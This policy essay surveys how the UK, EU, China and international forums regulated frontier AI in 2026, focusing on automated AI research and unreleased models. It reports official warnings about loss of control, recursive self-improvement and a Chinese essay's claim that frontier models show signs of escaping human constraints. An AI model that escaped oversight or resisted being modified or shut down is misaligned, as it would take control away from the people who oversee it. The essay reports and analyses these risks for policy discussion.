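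The committee's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on November 18. Seven of its 11 members belong to the governing party, yet it concluded that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, among them:

- no legal power to obtain access to models
- no duty to report incidents
- no power to restrict or halt deployment
- too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release

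Automated AI R&D falls into the last gap. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that the committee considers a world leader, tests frontier models. But it is not a regulator, and it sees unreleased models only because companies agree to show them.

In a letter to the prime minister dated November 29, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Its leaders were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote, as Self (2026) reports in *Burnham*, that clear evidence of recursive self-improvement might arrive only once the process was under way. If they are right, a government that waits for proof before legislating will probably act too late, but the same uncertainty makes it hard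 to say what the law should require.

Burnham quoted the letter to senior MPs the next day. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes four principles that Burnham wanted to take to the G20: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and keeping AI a force for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the labs, an idea that also appears in the SAFE AI Act and in Amodei's principles. He also told MPs that the national cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, although some of the increase may be because organisations have become readier to blame AI.

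Burnham was the first head of government to name recursive self-improvement as a danger, and he had an official assessment to draw on. His immediate domestic measures were modest and placed no duties on AI companies. He set up a cabinet committee on AI, ordered reviews of government cyber defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and promised an amendment on whether public services should come under new cybersecurity rules.

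A British government with a Commons majority can pass nearly any law it wants, whereas a bill in Washington can be blocked at many points, so Britain's delay in regulating AI probably has other causes. The committee noted that American and Chinese firms, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Ministers may fear that strict rules would damage the goodwill that the AI Security Institute depends on for access. They also want economic growth. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* describes campaigners urging Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, to resist American pressure against regulation.

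British politicians also disagree about which harms a law should address. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published three days after the letter on superintelligence, concentrates on discrimination, privacy and deepfakes. It describes the law as "patchy and confused" and calls for immediate action. A single bill could cover both these harms and the risks of superintelligence, but it would take longer to write and would face more opposition.

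### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The EU is the largest jurisdiction with binding duties aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing these duties. It allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with New York's limit of $1 million for a first violation.

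The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) supplies it. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still demonstrate compliance with the Act in some other way.

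Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible causes includes self-improvement and models that create or improve other AI systems on their own. The code also lists the ability to automate AI R&D among the capabilities developers should consider when they look for risks. European regulators therefore require companies to examine and manage automated AI R&D as a route to loss of control, but they do not limit how much of it a company may do.

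The code also lets each company define its own levels of risk and decide which it considers acceptable, subject to the judgement of the Commission's AI Office. Two companies could set different thresholds for automated research and both comply, at least until the office objects. This flexibility makes sense while the science of testing is immature, but critics see the same flexibility as a weakness in voluntary company frameworks.

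The AI Act also has a gap for unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The gap is partial, because a developer preparing a model for sale in Europe has to assess its risks during development. But a lab could keep a research model permanently in-house and use it to write the code for a commercial successor. The research model might then never come under the EU's requirements, even though its successor would have to meet them.

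Breese notes that politicians in the EU have proposed laws specifically on superintelligence, but no country had adopted one by October 2026. Members of the European Parliament have less power to introduce such a law than MPs or members of Congress, because normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation. They can amend proposed legislation and press the Commission to enforce existing laws.

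### China and the *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"). 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The argument is essentially I. J. Good's from 1965, with an added warning about AI's goals.

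The passage is a single sentence in a long essay, at the end of a paragraph on deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Much of the rest of the essay is about inequality between countries. It cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models, and criticises unnamed states for export controls and exclusive clubs.

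The essay's recommendations are much milder than its warning, and it does not call for slower development. It recommends red lines that nobody may cross, systems for early warning and emergency response, and keeping AI under human control at all times. But it also defends each country's right to choose its own regulatory model, and it proposes to begin cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Starting with easy subjects can build trust between rivals, but it would also leave loss of control until later, which is a problem if the danger is as near as the essay implies.

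An essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, says that AI might end humanity. Editors there do not print such a claim accidentally, and cadres across the country read the journal for guidance on acceptable language. The essay therefore shows what officials are willing to have discussed in the party's name, but it is weaker evidence of a policy decision. Its byline is probably a pen name, so it carries much less authority than an essay by a national leader, and neither kind of essay is a regulation. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

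*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up published on the journal's website, 求是网, on November 27, reproduces only the final part of the essay. It includes the recommendations, among them human control, but not the sentence on survival. Because it is an excerpt, the omission doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but the selection suggests which part the editors most wanted to circulate.

The essay had precedents. In January the party's main newspaper ran *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a dialogue between 彭 and 曾 (2026) on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, a translation by Cowhig (2026), shows that in September state media carried the warnings from Anthropic's researchers within two days. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, an interview by 张 (2026), Nicolas Miailhe, who co-leads the association AI Safety Connect, says that China's official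 AI safety framework of September 2026 names loss of control as a risk. He also argues for slowing the race, which Chinese editors were evidently willing to print. These texts count against the suspicion, voiced in Congress in 2025, that nobody in China was discussing the dangers.

Official concern has not visibly restrained Chinese companies, which talk openly about self-improvement as a goal. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

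On November 3 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Depending on how officials write them, the standards could cover models before release, which the current rules mostly do not. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments and registration for many services offered to the public, with close attention to political content, but they exempt technology that a company has not offered to the public in China. A Chinese lab using an unreleased model for AI research would fall into much the same gap as a lab in Europe.

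### Public opinion across countries

The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries the same question it asks Americans. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that a median of 34% across those countries were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, with Australia, Brazil and Greece close behind, while in South Korea it was 16%. The interviews took place in early 2025, before the warnings of 2026.

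Pew also asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The median was 55%, but only 44% of Americans did, against 89% of Indians and 22% of Greeks. In American polls, people commonly want more regulation but doubt that their government can provide it, a combination that is not universal.

British opinion on strict AI rules looks similar to American opinion. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 87% of adults supported a law making developers prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than humans. The poll asked about each policy on its own and a campaign group paid for it, so these figures have the same weaknesses as the American ones. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that worry grew around the time of the September warnings, but YouGov's *Britons are concerned about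 AI* found that half of Britons still use AI every week. In a House of Lords debate in June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

There is less evidence from China. When the polling firm Ipsos asked people in 32 countries in 2024 whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, 83% in China agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the state promotes, and people tend to agree with statements in surveys. These problems could account for part of the 44-point gap, but probably not all of it. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, which did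 not ask people whether they agreed with statements, found a weak preference for safety in China, which is also consistent with a more favourable view of AI there.

None of these surveys included a question about AI that does AI research. They compare general feelings about the technology, so they can't show whether people in Britain, China or the United States would accept the drawbacks of slowing such research down.

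### International forums

The second *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio and released in February 2026, considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate sharply. It named AI that speeds up AI research as a possible cause of acceleration. Nine months later, the AI Security Institute told Burnham that there was already evidence of this effect. Official assessments had clearly shifted, although the two groups worked separately and neither was sure how far the process would go.

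Diplomatic texts have been less specific. On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so each can decide when testing is appropriate.

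The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and their absence matters at least as much as the signatures. In September, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had endorsed the call for a slowdown, but his personal statement did not lead to a commitment from the company. An agreement without the two leading countries can't settle the worry that a rival will carry on. Shared incident alerts are still useful, because a warning about a model's behavior helps other labs even if some labs never send one.

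On November 23 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That deadline is about four months before OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. The UN includes every country that matters, but large negotiations are slow. Even the *Qiushi* essay, which favors working through the UN, criticizes talks on technical standards for often taking years.

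Britain's plan falls between these two. Burnham wants a G20 agreement in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China and is much smaller than the UN, but it works by consensus and cannot enforce what its leaders sign. The two powers have given some sign that they might accept a limited text. After meeting President Xi Jinping in November, President Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary said they wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, as jacquesthibs points out.

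All these texts could endorse human control without addressing automated AI R&D. A government can sincerely promise that people will stay in charge while its companies hand more research to AI each month, because every company thinks its own supervision is adequate. An agreement to restrain the research itself would need a shared measure of how much of it AI does, and inspectors whom rival states would allow into their labs.

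### Where concern has led to binding rules

The table compares the rules in force in late 2026, with California included as the American law that deals most directly with unreleased models.

| Jurisdiction | Binding duties for frontier developers | AI research with unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Outside the Act if the model is used only for research before release |
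| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier models | Testing by voluntary agreement |
| China | Security assessment and registration for many public services | Exempt if the technology is not offered to the public |
| California | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | Framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use |

The jurisdictions that have acted on AI already had a legal tradition or an interest that applied to it. The EU already regulated the safety of products sold in its market, which is big enough that foreign companies accept its terms. China already controlled what people could publish online. California is home to most of the leading American developers. Public concern does not explain which jurisdictions acted, since Britain has no law on frontier AI despite public worry, and China has detailed rules even though its public is comparatively hopeful.

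Each government mostly regulated what it was used to regulating, so the rules are strongest on products and public services and weakest on research inside a lab. Concern about loss of control influenced the details, as the EU's code shows, but no jurisdiction has yet set a binding limit on automated AI R&D. The United States and China could impose one on the leading developers, but each fears falling behind the other. Britain's prime minister has been blunter about the danger than either president, but Britain has few such developers to regulate.
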